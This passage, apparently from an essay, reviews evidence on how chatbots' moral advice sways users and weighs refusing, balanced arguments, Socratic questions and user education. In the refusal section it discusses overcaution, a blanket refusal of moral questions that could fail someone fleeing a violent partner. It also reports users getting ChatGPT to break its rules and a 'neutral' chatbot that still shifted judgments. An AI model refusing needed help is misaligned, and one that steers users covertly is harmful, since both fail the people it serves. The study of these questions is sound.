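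That advice could apply beyond counselling. A man who asks about a quarrel with his brother may mention that he has slept badly and that his dog has just died, and the model might then judge the brother more harshly than it otherwise would. A developer can't keep upset people away from a general assistant the way one can keep a chainsaw out of a nursery, to borrow an example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins. But it could decide that the assistant should not judge an absent person's guilt when the user is plainly distressed. Such a narrow restriction would be more practical than a ban and easier to test.

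### Declining to answer

Researchers and philosophers have suggested four main ways to limit the influence of moral advice. The assistant could decline to give it, present several arguments, or respond with questions, and users could be taught to handle it better. The evidence for all four is thin and mostly indirect.

Krügel and colleagues note that well-meaning developers can train chatbots to decline to answer moral questions. They had earlier doubted that rules against answering would solve the problem, since ChatGPT already had some and users could get it to break them. Neither of their experiments included a group that read a refusal, so the experiments don't show whether refusing reduces a chatbot's influence. It probably does, because a refusal contains no recommendation to follow. But a user who asks whether she did something terrible could take a refusal as a sign that she did.

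Declining to answer moral questions would be a big change from current practice, since none of the models that Ayad and Mitra tested refused. It could also do serious harm in individual cases. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser and won't start. They use the example to show how hard it is to define misuse of a machine. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that can't take her situation into account is hardly better than one that can. A chatbot with a blanket rule against moral questions would be like the car that can't, because it would decline to answer even if the same woman asked whether it would be wrong to leave.

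### Presenting several arguments

An assistant could instead give the best case for each side and no verdict of its own. Indirect evidence suggests this might reduce its influence on users' judgments. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons shifted people's judgments no more than advice without any. If the recommendation causes most of the effect, leaving it out could reduce the effect a lot, even if the arguments remain.

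But neither team tested an answer that gave arguments without a recommendation. The closest evidence comes from Wolff, whose participants saw conflicting advice from an AI and a human side by side and judged it by its content. That differs from one assistant presenting both sides, and advice judged by its content may still have just as much influence. An assistant also has to choose which arguments to include, how to word them and which to put last. If it gives three strong reasons for the woman to call her sister and two weak ones against, it favors calling even though it doesn't recommend it.

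Presenting both sides is also a poor answer to some questions. A user deciding whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop may benefit from hearing the case for each choice, but a balanced list would be grotesque if she asked whether it is acceptable for her partner to hit her. The developer would need the assistant to recognise which questions are open, and that is itself a moral judgment.

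### Asking questions back

The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed would have the user do more of the reasoning. This addresses a central concern of the paper by Landes and colleagues, that people will defer to an advisor instead of judging its reasons for themselves. They give the example of a friend who warns against buying an expensive mountain bike. The buyer may know that the friend knows nothing about bikes, but she can still see his point when he reminds her that she only wants to cycle five flat miles to work.

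Landes and colleagues think that people can grow morally by judging a chatbot's reasons, and that deferring to it threatens this growth. If they are right, reducing chatbots' influence is the wrong goal. An assistant that asks questions might change as many minds as one that gives verdicts, while leaving people better able to explain what they think and why. An experiment that only counted changed judgments would miss this benefit.

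However, neither they nor Krügel and colleagues tested an assistant that asks questions. Questions can also steer people. "Had you promised her that you would come?" and "Did she know how your father treated you?" are both reasonable questions for the woman who missed the wedding, but they lead towards different verdicts. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues built presented itself as neutral and still shifted people's ratings. Even an assistant built with good intentions might create dependence. Nautilus's interview about the Socratic assistant includes the concern that such systems could erode users' moral skills if they don't protect users' autonomy. Someone who can't think through a quarrel without a machine's questions may have lost some of the ability to reach a decision alone, even though the final decision is still theirs.

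### Teaching users

Krügel and colleagues would rather teach users about the limits of chatbots. They believe that people who understand these limits and have firm moral convictions will rely on chatbots less readily, but they did not test this. The simplest such lesson is telling people that their advisor is a chatbot, and this did little or nothing to protect them in the experiments with fixed advice.

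People might learn more from experience with a chatbot than from a label. In their first paper, Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people become wary of an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, though they doubt that ordinary users would discover ChatGPT's inconsistency for themselves. An experiment by Landes and colleagues is a fairly direct test of whether seeing mistakes makes people wary. Their chatbot first gave some people ridiculous answers. On a scale from −50 to 50, these people rated its advice at −33, compared with 38 among those who got sensible answers.

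Yet the chatbot's next piece of advice influenced both groups about equally, and the first group's average rating rose back to about zero after that one sensible-sounding answer. The experiment could have missed a small protective effect, but the results give little reason to hope that bad experiences will make users careful. People seem to judge each answer afresh, so an assistant that is usually sensible and occasionally wrong will rarely make them wary.

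A good course could still do better than a bad experience by teaching people to ask the same question twice in separate conversations, or to tell the story as the other person would and see whether the verdict changes. These habits would expose inconsistency and one-sidedness directly, which a general warning about AI does not. Deciding on one's own view before asking did not stop many participants in the study by Tamura and colleagues from reversing their verdicts.

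Researchers could compare all of these approaches in one trial. They would recruit people with a real conflict, record what each person thinks, and randomly assign them to receive a verdict, a refusal, arguments for both sides, questions, a short lesson followed by a verdict, or no advice. A week later, they would ask each person to judge the conflict again, explain that judgment, and judge a similar case with one important detail changed. The explanation and the changed case would show whether people had understood something or had only been persuaded.
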